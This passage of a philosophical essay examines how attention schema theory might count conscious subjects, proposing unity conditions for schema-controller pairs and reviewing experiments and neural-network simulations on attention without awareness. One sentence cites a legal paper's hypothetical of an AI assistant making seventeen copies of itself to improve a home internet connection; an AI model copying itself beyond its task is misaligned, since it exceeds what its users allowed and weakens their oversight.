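The indicator is also unclear about whether a controller must be present. A schema might enable control even when no controller is using it, just as a map in a drawer enables navigation. In this weak sense, the lone schema in the table would have the indicator property. If "enabling" instead means that the model currently contributes to control, only a schema paired with a controller has the property, and the lone schema does not. Even on this second reading, which is the most favourable to the pair rule, the unit counted is the schema, and control is a condition it must meet.

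Butlin and colleagues were not trying to count subjects. The abstract of the journal version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), says that indicators can inform credences (degrees of confidence) about whether particular AI systems are conscious. Someone using the method starts with a particular system and adjusts her confidence that it is conscious. The method has no step for adding a second subject if she finds a second predictive model in the system. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* is more sceptical and argues that we should remain agnostic even about an AI with all the proposed markers. On that view, we can't use the indicator to decide between zero subjects and one, let alone between one and two.

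### The cerebellum and the chemical plant

The controller rule seems to count too many subjects if it covers every controller that uses a model. On one account, the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, uses models of the body to control movement. A computer in a chemical plant may use a model of a reactor to keep its temperature steady. If model-based control were enough to make a subject, every person's cerebellum would be a second subject, and the plant's computer would be a subject too.

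A defender of Graziano's theory can reply that the thing modelled must be attention. A model of a reactor or an arm, like a thermostat's model of temperature, contains nothing about awareness. The reply works equally well for the pair rule, which applies only to attention schemas.

But it does not exclude everything we might want to exclude. An operating system has a scheduler that decides which program gets the processor next. A scheduler could estimate how much processing each program is getting, predict how changing the priorities would alter this, and set them accordingly. The programs compete for limited processing, and the winners have more influence on what the computer does. This competition is close to attention as Graziano and Webb define it, and such a scheduler would have a model of it.

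So the reply must also require a read-out, meaning that the model's content must be able to reach a judgment or report of awareness. The scheduler might display a list showing that the video player has 40 per cent of the processor, but this would report the model's content without attributing awareness to anything. To attribute awareness, the computer would need to connect the model of the competition with a model of itself as an agent, as the brain does when it binds S to A and V. Together, these restrictions exclude the cerebellum, the chemical plant and the scheduler.

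All three are excluded because they lack a description of attention that can support a claim to awareness, and the schema rule already depends on such a description. Their control doesn't exclude them, since all three control the thing they model, which is why they were a problem. If we add the same restrictions to the controller rule, we count controllers that use a reportable attention schema, which is close to counting pairs.

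An experiment could in principle separate the two jobs. Normandale and colleagues propose finding a variable inside an AI model that seems to represent the model's own attention, then disturbing it. If this predictably changes both what the model prioritises and what it reports, they would take this as evidence that the reports refer to something real inside the system. Partial results would be more informative for counting. A variable that affected only reports would resemble the lone schema, and one that affected only priorities would resemble a control model without a read-out. Normandale and colleagues do not offer the test as a way to count anything, and a positive result for one variable would not rule out a second schema elsewhere.

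### Published ways of counting minds

No one appears to have published a count of subjects based on attention schema theory. How to count minds was much discussed in 2025 and 2026, mostly because AI systems are hard to divide into individuals, but the main proposals use other criteria.

Some of them are deliberately practical. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts AI systems by the social and economic roles they fill. If one model on one cluster of processors provides a hundred virtual friends, he aims to count a hundred, because that is how many the users meet. The schema rule could give a hundred, one or none for the same cluster, depending on what was inside it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, focus on legal liability. They imagine an AI assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, and ask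 whether the law should treat the result as one agent or eighteen. They want the law to identify stable units with coherent goals, and they say the case for this does not depend on whether the AIs are conscious.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) surveys the more philosophical proposals about language models. One could identify a mind with the model itself, with a particular piece of hardware running it, or with the model as it runs in a single conversation, which the paper calls a virtual instance. David Chalmers prefers a "thread", a series of successive virtual instances that continue the same conversation, so a mind could survive a change of model mid-conversation. Jonathan Birch thinks only single passes through the network and physical implementations are plausible candidates for consciousness. Beckmann and Butlin defend the virtual instance, along with two views that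 give a role to the persona a model adopts.

Beckmann and Butlin's argument for virtual instances does refer to attention. In a language model, "attention" is the operation that connects earlier parts of a text to later ones by carrying information forward. They argue that these connections are rich enough to unify a mind throughout a conversation. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token (a word or piece of a word) draws on 64,000 of them. But these connections are part of the attention mechanism, not a model of it, so a conversation could have all 64,000 without having an attention schema.

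Beckmann and Butlin also report Shiller's distinction between "systems-first" and "patterns-first" approaches. In a systems-first approach, we pick out a physical system and then check whether it has the right functional organisation. In a patterns-first approach, we look for the organisation and let it determine which physical parts are involved. Graziano's conditions are systems-first, since they start with a brain. The schema and pair rules are patterns-first, so we could at least try them on twins who share brain tissue without first deciding how many brains there are.

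The theory closest to the pair rule is probably Frank Heile's, which is separate from Graziano's. In *The Modeler-Schema Theory of Consciousness* (2025), Heile divides a human into a Modeler that builds a model of the world, a Controller that chooses actions, and a Targeter that selects what receives focused attention. He pairs each of these, and the human as a whole, with a "schema agent" that regulates it. He finds only one subject among these four pairs, the Modeler's schema agent, which he calls the "minimal phenomenal subject" because he thinks it is the smallest agent in which experience occurs. The Targeter's schema agent, which looks most like an attention schema, is not conscious in his view.

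Heile therefore does not treat pairing as enough to make a subject. He says that regulation alone is insufficient and that the Modeler's schema agent is special because it generates the qualities of experience and uses them to check the model of the world for errors. This is a large claim, and his proposed experiment would test only one optional part of it. His emphasis on the smallest subject is still useful. In his account, larger systems that contain the Modeler's schema agent are conscious only derivatively and do not count as extra subjects, which avoids counting a man, his brain, and his brain plus spinal cord separately. If we applied the same idea to attention schema theory, we would look for the smallest thing that can attribute awareness to itself. It would have to include the schema, the self-model and the read-out. It would include the controller only if a schema must steer something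 in order to describe attention.

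## What makes one pair rather than two

The pair rule needs a unity condition to handle cases such as one schema serving two controllers. A unity condition is a requirement that parts must meet to belong to one pair rather than two. Attention schema theory does not supply one, but some of its claims suggest candidates, and philosophers and systems theorists have proposed others for different purposes.

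### Loops and largest sets

Counting closed loops is the simplest idea, but it would count one pair as two. A closed loop is a route of influence that returns to where it started, and even the numerical loop, with attention at *a* and the schema's estimate at *m*, contains two. One runs from attention to the schema, then to the controller and back to attention. The other runs between the controller and the schema alone, because the schema uses each command to predict where attention will go next.

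A brain may have more connections than that. Suppose that what a person attends to can change her goals, which affects the controller directly, and that the schema's signals compete for processing, which affects attention directly. Each of the three parts then influences the other two, and the diagram has five closed loops. Three link two parts each, and two pass through all three in opposite directions. There is only one attention, one schema and one controller, so neither the total number of loops nor the number that pass through all three parts is a sensible count of pairs.

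Counting sets of parts works better. This rule takes the largest sets in which every part influences every other, directly or through other members, and counts those that contain an attention, a schema and a controller. Graph theorists call such a set a strongly connected component. These sets never overlap. If two of them shared a part, influence could pass through it from any member of one set to any member of the other and back, so they would be one set. The system with five loops therefore counts as one. Because only the largest sets count, the rule doesn't count a man's brain again when we leave out a few cells.

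But this strict rule puts far too much into each set, because any influence counts, however weak or indirect. Two friends talking over lunch affect each other's attention with every remark, so all six of their parts fall into one set, and the rule gives only one pair of schema and controller.

### Weak and strong coupling

A small illustrative calculation shows what the strict rule misses. Suppose that two control loops have errors *e*₁ and *e*₂, which are the distances between each attention and its target. At each step, each loop keeps half of its own error and takes on a share *c* of the other's:

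new *e*₁ = 0.5*e*₁ + *c* *e*₂

new *e*₂ = 0.5*e*₂ + *c* *e*₁

If the errors start at *e*₁ = 1 and *e*₂ = 0, as if a distractor had pulled only one of the attentions off target, they are 0.5 and *c* after one step, and 0.25 + *c*² and *c* after two.

If *c* is 0.01, the errors after two steps are about 0.25 and 0.01. The disturbed loop has removed three-quarters of its error, and the other loop is barely affected. If *c* is 0.4, the errors are 0.41 and 0.40, too close to show which loop the distractor hit. Under the strict rule, both cases count as one set because *c* is above zero.

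The contrast arises because the sum and the difference of the errors shrink at different rates. Each step multiplies the sum by 0.5 + *c* and the difference by 0.5 − *c*. With *c* at 0.4, these factors are 0.9 and 0.1, so the difference almost disappears within a few steps while the sum shrinks slowly, and a single number soon describes both loops. With *c* at 0.01, the factors are 0.51 and 0.49, and the loops correct their errors almost separately. These errors also become nearly equal eventually, but the smaller takes 58 steps to reach about four-fifths of the larger, and by then both are below 10⁻¹⁷.

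Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak, but not negligible, compared with those inside them. He illustrates this with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good but imperfect insulators, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, temperatures vary from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours, the cubicles in each room have nearly the same temperature but the rooms still differ, and after several days the whole building is nearly uniform. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, a room affects the others only through its average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough.

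If we count this way, the friends at lunch are two units. Each friend's schema and controller exchange signals several times a second, while a remark from one friend to the other takes seconds to make and may have no effect.

The count in the building also depends on how long we wait, with several units after a few hours and only one after a few days. For attention, the natural interval is the time a loop takes to correct an error. If errors spread between two loops much more slowly than each loop corrects its own, the loops are separate for purposes of control. Simon's idea doesn't set how much slower the spread has to be, and he grants that the number of nearly decomposable systems depends on how small we require the outside interactions to be.

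The blog post *Simon on complexity* (2013) mentions a further problem, causal non-linearity, where some effects are out of proportion to their causes. Attention seems especially prone to this because it is a competition between signals. When two are almost tied, a slight influence from another loop can decide which one wins, so a link that is weak on average can sometimes have a large effect.

### Sharing a competition or a schema

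To form one pair, parts might have to influence each other strongly, or share one competition for resources, one schema that covers the competition, one represented self, or one read-out.

A shared competition does not seem to determine what counts as one pair, even though the theory defines attention as a competition. Suppose a company runs two of Graziano's simulated people on one overloaded server. When one thinks hard, the other slows down, so their signals compete for the same processing. Yet each has her own schema, controller and memories, and there seem to be two subjects. Conversely, one ordinary person has many competitions. For example, signals inside the left eye do not compete with signals inside the right.

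We could require only that all the signals compete at a final stage to influence the same decisions and memories. That rule excludes the people on the server, but only because we have already decided which decisions and memories belong to whom.

Sharing a schema is more central to the theory. Graziano and Webb expect the schema to cover whatever attention covers, including emotions and thoughts as well as objects such as apples. Yet a woman's brain might model her visual attention in one place and her attention to sounds in another, and use both models to decide whether to go on reading or listen to the radio. She would seem to be one subject with a schema in two parts. Conversely, one patch of tissue might hold descriptions of two competitions that never affected each other, and these would be two schemas. So before we can apply the condition, we need a criterion other than location for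 what counts as one schema.

### Strong influence by any route

Strong mutual influence is not enough either. Two strangers could wear headsets that jolt each one's attention whenever the other's drifts. If the jolts were strong enough, errors would spread between the strangers as they do when *c* is 0.4. But if one is reading a novel and the other a map, and neither has a schema that describes the other's attention, they still seem to be two subjects.

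We also cannot measure influence by looking only at the most obvious connection. Surgeons produce a split brain by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres. But Hurley (1994), in *Unity and Objectivity*, points out that people born without a corpus callosum pass almost all the tests of unity that split-brain patients fail. They probably use other pathways inside the brain.

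Hurley then imagines someone born without a corpus callosum who has always relied on external means, such as moving her eyes so that both hemispheres receive the same information. She sees no reason in principle why such means could not support a unified consciousness. If she is right, a unity condition should depend on how well a link works, not on whether it stays inside the skull. This makes the condition harder to apply, because the friends at lunch also have an external link.

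### Representing oneself as one

In her lecture, Hurley gives a general argument that a system can represent itself as one subject without being one. She develops the argument further in her 1998 book *Consciousness in Action*.

Suppose a thought that *p* and a thought that *q* occur at the same time. There may or may not also be a thought that *p* and *q*, and there need not be one if the two thoughts belong to different people. Something has to determine whether the thoughts belong together, and Hurley asks whether their content could do so.

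Adding "I" to the content of thoughts doesn't settle whether they belong to one subject. "I am thinking that *p*" and "I am thinking that *q*" don't imply that anyone is thinking both, unless the same person has both thoughts. Adding a name doesn't settle it either, since two women called Susan Hurley could each think of herself as the only Susan Hurley, and each would be wrong. Hurley calls this the "just more content" argument, because whatever we add is more content, and its unity with the rest also needs explaining.

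*Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism*, a study of the 1998 book, illustrates the point with two states, one with the content that an object is a pencil and the other with the content that it is red. We might try to unite them by adding a state with the content that the two belong to the same perspective, but then we would have three states to unite.

The argument is about conscious states, but it also applies if a subject is a system that attributes awareness to itself. Graziano's Bio You and Sim You each have a model of a single self with the same name and the same childhood, and there are still two of them. A schema that depicted one mind spanning both hemispheres would not thereby connect the hemispheres. Representing oneself as one could still help to *cause* unity, for instance by leading a person to reconcile her plans, but then the reconciled plans, not the representation, would unify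 her.

Hurley concludes that something outside the content must settle questions of unity. According to *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism*, Hurley suggests in her book two conditions that might each be necessary for unity and might together be enough. The first is that the states depend on one shared knot of loops between sensory input and motor output, and the second is that their contents are coherent with one another. The first condition resembles a requirement of strong mutual influence. To illustrate the second, Hurley imagines a split-brain patient whose right hand indicates that he sees just one light, which is red, while his left hand indicates that he sees just one light, which is green. No single experience could be of just one light that is both wholly red and wholly green, so we attribute the contents to two centres of consciousness. But coherence alone isn't enough for unity,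 since two strangers may have consistent thoughts.

### Sharing a read-out

A single read-out, such as one speech system, does not guarantee a single pair of schema and controller. Two schemas could feed the same speech system, which would voice whichever had the stronger signal at the moment. A listener would hear one fluent speaker, but the claims would come from two descriptions of attention that no process ever compared.

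It may not be necessary either. *What is Relevant to the Unity of Consciousness?* (Marcel, 1994) describes an experiment in which ten people judged whether a barely visible light had come on between two sounds one second apart. On the same trial, they answered by blinking, pressing a button and speaking. In the later of the blocks in which they reported what they were aware of, they correctly answered "yes" by blinking on 77.5 per cent of the trials with a light, but aloud on only 57.5 per cent. On some trials a person answered "yes" with the button but "no" aloud. People did not notice these contradictions unless they could take their time responding.

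The difficulty of responding quickly in speech probably does not explain the whole gap between blinking and speaking. The gap was much smaller when Marcel asked the same people to guess whether the light had come on, whether or not they were aware of it. The figures were then 87.5 per cent for blinking and 80 per cent for speech. Marcel speculates that each kind of report has its own access to a person's experience, and that people's awareness of their own experiences is therefore not unitary. Even if he is right, few would conclude that each participant was three subjects. The contradictions depended on haste, which suggests that the separate reports normally draw on, or soon return to, a common description.

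We could test for a common description by asking people whether they are aware of two things together. A joint report would be good evidence of a common description at that moment, but the question might lead a brain to combine two descriptions that it had kept apart until then.

### A combined condition

None of the five conditions works alone, but combining strong influence with a shared schema can fix the faults of each. The headsets produce strong influence without any common description of attention. The unrelated descriptions in one patch of tissue are close together but do not influence each other. A better condition is that two loops belong to one pair when each strongly affects the other's operation through a description of attention that both use. Graziano does not propose this condition, but it uses only parts already in his theory.

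The condition seems to give sensible counts. The strangers with headsets count as two subjects, and so do the simulated people on the server, because the controllers in each case don't use a common description. The woman with the book and the radio counts as one, because her brain uses both of its models to manage both kinds of attention. Each of Marcel's participants counts as one if that participant's reports draw on the same schema.

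The friends at lunch are a harder case. People model other minds as well as their own, so each friend's brain may contain a description that covers both friends' attention. But only the controller in the same brain can use that description, and the other friend's controller relies on a different one. Similarly, the daughter's controller does not use her father's model of her attention, however well he directs it to the heron, so his model and her controller are not a pair.

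### Shared parts

One schema might describe two attentions. Suppose the attentions are at 10 and 3, both should be at 10, and the schema has only one estimate, their average of 6.5. The controller sends both attentions the command 0.5(10 − 6.5), which is 1.75. As it repeats this procedure, the average approaches 10 while the attentions approach 13.5 and 6.5. The schema then describes attention as on target when neither attention is. This is one pair by the combined condition, though it controls attention poorly. If the tissue held a separate estimate for each attention and neither estimate ever affected the other's corrections, there would be two schemas and two pairs.

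In the toy system where one schema serves two controllers, suppose one controller aims for 10 and the other for 0, and each corrects half of the error it finds in *m*. Their commands add up to 5 − *m*, so attention settles at 5 and neither goal is met. This system looks like one subject with conflicting goals, and under the condition it also has one pair, because both controllers use the same description.

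Simon found a similar overlap in economics. Most industries depend mainly on a few others, which makes an economy nearly decomposable, but consumption has strong links with almost all of them, so he had to modify the idea of decomposability to include it. A system with a shared part of this kind separates into units only if we ignore that part. We have to include a shared schema, because without it neither loop could support a claim to awareness.

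In the reverse case, there are two schemas for one attention, each with its own controller. This resembles an aeroplane with dual controls, where each pilot has her own estimate of the plane's height and her own control column. The pilots strongly influence each other, because whatever one does changes what the other has to correct.

The count then depends on what happens when the schemas disagree. If the system compares the two estimates and uses each to correct the other, they work as one description and there is one pair. If one schema keeps placing attention at 9 while the other places it at 5, and each guides its own controller, the loops have no common description and there are two pairs that share an attention. Adding a pair therefore requires a separate description, not just an extra controller or an extra attention, so applying the combined condition amounts to counting the schemas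 that belong to loops.

Duplicates that always agree are harder to tell from a single shared schema. Hurley raises this problem for experiences, starting from Justine Sergent's experiments with split-brain patients. Sergent showed a digit to each hemisphere, and the patients could not judge whether the digits were the same but apparently could judge which was higher.

In Hurley's hypothetical version, one hemisphere supports a conscious perception of a 6 and the other of a 7, and the patient is also conscious that the number on the right is higher. There may be one such comparison, unified with each perception although the perceptions are not unified with each other, or each hemisphere may have its own copy. The patient could not find out by introspection, because nothing in the content of a copy reveals that there is another. Hurley argues that whatever makes the difference must be objective,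 though she allows that sometimes nothing may make it. For schemas, an experimenter could in principle alter the description in one loop and see whether the other loop's commands changed immediately, in which case the loops would share a schema, or did not, in which case there would be two copies.

Real patients may not provide an example of partial sharing. Marcel reports that Seymour, Reuter-Lorenz and Gazzaniga tested two patients with a completely cut corpus callosum and found that neither could make Sergent's higher-or-lower judgment above chance. They also found that a patient who sees only one digit can do well without combining any information, by guessing that the other digit is lower if hers is 6 or more and higher if hers is 4 or less. With the digits 1 to 9 and no equal pairs, this strategy succeeds seven times in nine. When the researchers chose digits that made it useless, performance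 fell to chance.

### When there may be no definite number

The combined condition requires loops to affect each other *strongly*, so it has borderline cases. The two coupled loops show how gradual the change can be:

| *c* | *e*₁ after two steps | *e*₂ after two steps | *e*₂ as a share of *e*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 38% |
| 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 69% |
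| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 88% |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 98% |

No row stands out as the one where two units become one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson make the same kind of argument about conscious subjects, using a case from the philosopher Luke Roelofs in which two separate conscious brains are joined one neural connection at a time until they form a single subject. They see four possibilities. The number of subjects might stay the same throughout, there might never have been any subjects, or the number might change, either suddenly at one connection or gradually.

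Schwitzgebel and Nelson set aside the view that the number of subjects never changes, which appeals mainly to radical panpsychists, and the view that there are no subjects at all. They find a sudden change implausible because one tiny connection would have to make the difference between two subjects and one. A defender of sudden changes must also hold that no way of joining two subjects has an unclear stage, and they know of no good argument for such a sweeping claim. They conclude that the number of subjects can be indeterminate or can be something other than a whole number.

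The strict rule implies just such a sudden change, from two pairs when *c* is zero to one when *c* is any greater. Schwitzgebel and Nelson identify integrated information theory as a theory of consciousness whose mathematics always gives a whole number. They think it draws implausibly sharp lines for that reason.

But gradual changes can have sudden effects. In the coupled loops, errors fade when *c* is below 0.5 and grow when it is above. Schwitzgebel and Nelson acknowledge examples such as water freezing and beams snapping, but reply that outside quantum physics even these changes have intermediate stages when we look closely. In any case, the threshold at 0.5 marks where the loops stop working, which is different from where two pairs become one.

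Cases of shared parts lead to the same conclusion. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine two aliens who each have a million experiences of their own and share one, the faint sound of a distant motor. The aliens are plausibly two subjects. In a second case, a system has a million shared experiences and just two that are not unified with each other, a green dot at the left edge of vision and a red dot at the right. This system is plausibly one subject with a tiny disunity. If the aliens' brains slowly fused, they would pass from the first case to the second through stages that were neither clearly two subjects nor clearly one.

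One could avoid indeterminacy here by counting overlapping bundles separately, just as two sets are still two when they share nearly all their members. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that this would mean counting two subjects in a system that worked almost exactly like one. The reply applies to schemas too, since it would be odd to count a second pair just because a brain held two copies of a schema that differed only in how they represented one faint distraction.

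Even when the number of subjects is indeterminate, parts of the description can be precise. Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe an AI system with a central computer in orbit and 200 robots on a planet, which might be indeterminate between one subject and 201. Calling it 101 subjects, the midpoint, would wrongly suggest 101 separate people. It would be more accurate to describe how closely each robot is connected to the central computer, as a meteorologist might map a bank of cloud without deciding how many clouds it contains.

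Many people will object that they cannot conceive of a number of subjects between one and two. We can imagine the tea drinker with his madeleine having the warmth and the taste together, or two people having one each. If we try to imagine something in between, we seem to get a single experience in which the taste is faint, which still belongs to one subject.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that the objector's demand is contradictory, because she wants to bring two experiences together in one unified act of imagination and also to imagine them as not fully unified. Nobody can do that, just as nobody can imagine having the tea drinker's warmth jointly with somebody else's experience of a piano sonata. A creature whose arms had partly independent minds might imagine such states with an imagination that was itself only partly unified. Humans' inability to do so counts no more against such states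 than their inability to imagine a bat's echolocation counts against the bat's experience.

This reply defeats the objection but doesn't show that indeterminate subjects exist. The case for them still depends on the gradual series. That case is stronger for pairs than for bundles of experiences, because a pair is an arrangement of mechanisms, and most people can conceive of a complicated machine that has no exact number of mechanisms. Someone who thinks that bundles of experiences must come in whole numbers could accept indeterminate pairs and deny that the number of pairs always matches the number of bundles.

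### Loops that stop and restart

The controller presumably sends no commands during dreamless sleep, and the loop resumes in the morning. If we count only working loops, the number of pairs falls from one to zero and then returns to one. The sleeper may still count as a subject throughout if it is enough that she could attribute awareness to herself once awake. Whether the same subject wakes up is a question about identity over time, which Hurley separates from unity at a time.

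Shorter gaps show that we cannot count working loops at a single instant. If the overloaded server runs its two simulated people in turn, for a few milliseconds each, only one loop is active at any instant, so we would never find more than one pair, although there are two. The count has to cover an interval long enough for each loop to complete at least one turn.

Over longer intervals, pairs can alternate. Marcel mentions fugue states and multiple personality as splits in which the separate consciousnesses have no simultaneous experience to share. Suppose a controller used one schema on weekdays and a completely different schema at weekends. There would be one pair on any given day and two over the week, because the weekday and weekend loops would share a controller but no description of attention.

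## A controller without a schema

In attention schema theory, a brain with a controller but no schema is like the simpler of Graziano and Webb's two brains. The controller might keep an apple's representation winning over its competitors for as long as a goal requires, but the brain would still have no basis for concluding that it is aware of the apple. Such a controller therefore adds no subject to the count.

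It is harder to establish whether such systems exist, but some early animals may be examples. In *A conceptual framework for consciousness* (2022), Graziano speculates that signals began to compete in the first nervous systems, at least 600 million years ago. He thinks the first vertebrates probably evolved a way of directing the eyes using the optic tectum, a part of the brain. A more sophisticated attention, which can shift while the eyes stay still, evolved in the forebrain, and he suggests that many mammals, birds and reptiles have it, along with a schema to help control it. On this timeline, animals may have aimed their eyes before any had a model of attention.

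Nobody can test the first vertebrates, so the evidence comes from people who attend to things without being aware of them, and from artificial agents. The human evidence is indirect because each participant presumably has an attention schema, which at most leaves out a particular flash. Participants' performance therefore shows how control suffers when a schema is incomplete, and this is only a rough guide to how well a controller would work without one.

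### Attention without awareness

An unseen stimulus usually gives the brain a weaker signal than a seen one. If someone controls their attention badly when they are unaware of a stimulus, they may lack a model of their attention to it or simply lack information about the stimulus. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, the 2026 review by Sushrut Thorat and Paras Chopra, finds that most experiments cannot separate these explanations.

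In an experiment McCormick published in 1997, a cue on one side of a screen meant that a target would probably appear on the other side. When participants reported seeing the cue, they identified targets faster on the opposite side, where targets were more likely to appear. When they did not see it, they were faster on the cue's own side. Graziano and Webb infer that attention was stuck on the unseen cue because the brain had no record of attending to it.

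But following the rule also requires knowing where the cue was. A participant who missed the cue could model her attention perfectly and still not know which way to shift it. Thorat and Chopra point out that McCormick neither measured nor matched the information available about the cue's location on seen and unseen trials. They make the same objection to Ben-Haim and colleagues (2021), who flashed every cue for 17 milliseconds and told participants to respond to the opposite location. People who rated themselves unaware of the cue did worse than chance, so the cue drew their responses to the wrong side, but they may also have had less information about where it was.

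An experiment by Tsushima and colleagues (2006) is more informative. Participants had to identify two digits in a rapid stream of letters while irrelevant dots moved in the background. The percentage of dots moving in the same direction varied from trial to trial. At 0 per cent, participants did relatively well with the digits. At 5 per cent, their performance dropped sharply, although the motion was too weak for them to tell its direction. At 20 per cent, the motion was much stronger but did not detectably impair performance. When the researchers lowered the contrast of the dots, participants needed a higher percentage to tell the direction, and the drop in performance also occurred at a higher percentage.

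The weaker signal did more harm, so we can't explain the result by saying that stronger distractors are more distracting. Graziano and Webb think participants could keep their attention off the motion only when they were aware of it. The brain scans fit this idea reasonably well. At around 5 per cent, an area that responds to motion was most active, while the lateral prefrontal cortex, which Tsushima and colleagues think suppresses distractions, showed little activity. With stronger motion, prefrontal activity rose and activity in the motion area fell.

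But a much simpler controller would produce the same pattern. Suppose it suppresses only motion signals above 10 per cent. Motion at 5 per cent would then get through and disrupt the task, while motion at 20 per cent would not. This controller detects motion but has no model of attention. Thorat and Chopra also allow that a stronger signal might trigger both awareness and control, without either depending on the other.

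Another concern is that Tsushima and colleagues' threshold was the point at which people could tell the direction of motion, whereas Graziano and Webb say their theory is about whether people think they have perceived something. An earlier experiment from Tsushima's group partly addresses this concern, because participants who watched a very similar display at 5 per cent did not report any coherent motion.

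### A direct test of the theory

Webb, Kean and Graziano (2016), in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention*, designed their experiments to test attention schema theory. They flashed a white spot to the left or right of where a participant was looking, then showed a ring on each side to mask it. Participants reported seeing the spot on 80 per cent of trials when the rings appeared about 100 milliseconds after the spot did, and on 30 per cent when the delay was about 50 milliseconds. A tilted line then appeared on one side, and participants pressed a key to indicate which way it leaned. People should respond faster to a line where their attention already is, so the extra time they took when the line was on the opposite side from the spot measured how much attention the spot had drawn.

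The experiment had 75 participants, 15 for each of five delays between the spot and the line. The unseen spot drew attention, and averaged over the delays it did not draw significantly less than the seen one. But attention to the seen spot stayed roughly constant from about 165 to 590 milliseconds, while attention to the unseen spot varied significantly. At 270 milliseconds the unseen spot drew more attention than the seen one. Webb and colleagues compare this variation to the wobble of an arm when the brain has lost its model of the arm's position.

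Webb and colleagues predicted two other effects from the same comparison and found both. Attention normally leaves an irrelevant flashed spot quickly and then briefly avoids its location. It did both less when participants were unaware of the spot. The spot's contrast also affected attention more when they were unaware of it, much as an outside push would move a poorly controlled arm more. Webb and colleagues caution that these results do not prove the theory, because other explanations might predict them too.

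Signal strength is one possible explanation. The spot was the same on every trial, but the rings followed the unseen spots sooner and may have interrupted the brain's processing of them. Webb and colleagues reply that a merely weaker signal would not have drawn *more* attention at 270 milliseconds. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation but, as Thorat and Chopra observe about reversals in general, it does not rule out every way signal strength might affect control.

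Awareness also does not seem to be just a greater amount of attention. In *Cortical networks involved in visual awareness independent of visual attention* (2016), a stimulus drew a similar amount of attention whether or not people were aware of it. This supports Graziano's distinction between attention and awareness, but similar attention does not ensure that people had equal information about the stimulus in both cases.

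### Blindsight and neglect

People with blindsight, a condition that can follow damage to the visual cortex, deny seeing anything in part of their visual field but can guess correctly about what is there. Graziano and Webb cite experiments in which a patient could attend to particular locations in the blind region. The patient did better on visual tasks at those locations but still reported no awareness of the stimuli.

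This is good evidence of attention to a stimulus without awareness of it, but weaker evidence that the patient's attention operated without a schema. The patient could have been aware of attending to a place on the right while being unaware of anything there, and a schema might then have helped keep attention on that place.

In another experiment, a blindsight patient, GY, had to report the location *opposite* a striped pattern. He could do this in his normal field. In his blind field he tended to give the pattern's actual location, and did so more often as its contrast increased. Poor information alone should have made him guess, so the pattern probably influenced his answer in a way he could not control. It is less clear that his lack of awareness was responsible. When he had to report the actual location, he was right 95 per cent of the time in the normal field and only 64 per cent in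 the blind field. He might also have struggled to report the opposite location if the signal had been conscious but equally poor.

In a later study with GY, experimenters matched the information in his two fields by using much fainter patterns in the normal one. He judged the patterns' arrangement correctly 76 per cent of the time in the normal field and 79 per cent in the blind field, but reported seeing them on 43 per cent and 3 per cent of trials respectively. He could also bet on his answers, and his bets predicted whether he was right better in the normal field (a correlation of 0.52, against 0.30 in the blind field). Unfortunately for the present question, the experiment was about judging one's own accuracy, not controlling attention.

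Graziano also cites hemispatial neglect, in which brain damage leaves a patient unaware of things on one side of space and unable to direct attention there properly. The most severe cases follow damage to the right temporoparietal junction, an area near the back of the brain that he thinks helps build the attention schema. Neglect therefore fits his theory, but an injury can destroy two abilities at once even if neither depends on the other, and he acknowledges that the brain network involved probably has many functions.

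Graziano concludes from this evidence that control of attention to an item "almost entirely breaks down" without consciousness of it. This seems too strong, because in the experiment with the white spots, attention to the unseen spot was less stable but no weaker overall. The human evidence supports a connection between awareness and better control, but it doesn't settle how much a controller could do without the schema.

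### Taking the schema out

In a simulation, a researcher can remove the schema and see what the controller does without it. Wilterson and Graziano did this in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent* (2021), using the ball-and-paddle task mentioned earlier. A black ball fell down a grid, and at each step every square outside a small attention window had a 50 per cent chance of turning black too. The agent could move the window. The hard-wired schema was a display of the window's position, and the agent needed it to learn to control its attention.

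In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Lotta Piefke and colleagues (2024) asked whether an agent would develop a schema by itself. They replaced the display of the window with a black square that the agent could move separately. The square began at the window's location, but nothing forced the agent to keep it there or rewarded it for doing so. After training, the agent used the square to help track its attention.

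The agent gained half a point for each step on which the ball was inside the window and lost half a point otherwise. The maximum tracking reward was 4, so there must have been eight steps, and we can convert each tracking reward into the average number of steps on which the agent kept its attention on the ball. The agent also gained 2 points if it caught the ball and lost 2 if it missed, so we can calculate the percentage of balls it caught from the catching reward.

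| Agent | Tracking reward | Steps on the ball, out of 8 | Catching reward | Balls caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With its learned schema | 3.74 | 7.7 | 1.73 | 93% |
| Schema scrambled | 0.93 | 4.9 | −0.03 | 49% |
| Trained without a schema | −0.39 | 3.6 | −0.84 | 29% |
| Schema removed after training | −0.82 | 3.2 | −0.89 | 28% |

The lowest scores exaggerate what a schema contributes, because an agent that has always had the square may be confused when it disappears. Piefke and colleagues consider it fairer to scramble the square, keeping it present but moving it at random. The agent trained without a square is the closest here to a controller that never had a schema. It did badly, but its training did not reach the standard the researchers required of the other agents.

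The agent's lack of memory may explain part of the difference. Wilterson and Graziano's agent stored earlier views of the grid, but Piefke and colleagues left this out to simplify the computation. Their agent had little besides the square to carry information from one step to the next, so removing the square removed a makeshift memory as well as a schema. They accept that a larger network, or one with a memory, might infer the window's position better from the grid alone. Wilterson and Graziano's result suggests that memory would not always be enough.

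The need for a schema also depended on the noise. Scrambling the schema did little harm when every square outside the window was black, because the clean window was obvious. It also did less harm when there was little noise. It did the most harm at intermediate levels, where the grid gave the agent too little information about its own attention. At 50 per cent noise, a separate network could work out the window's position 60 per cent of the time from the grid alone, and 81 per cent of the time from the grid and the square together.

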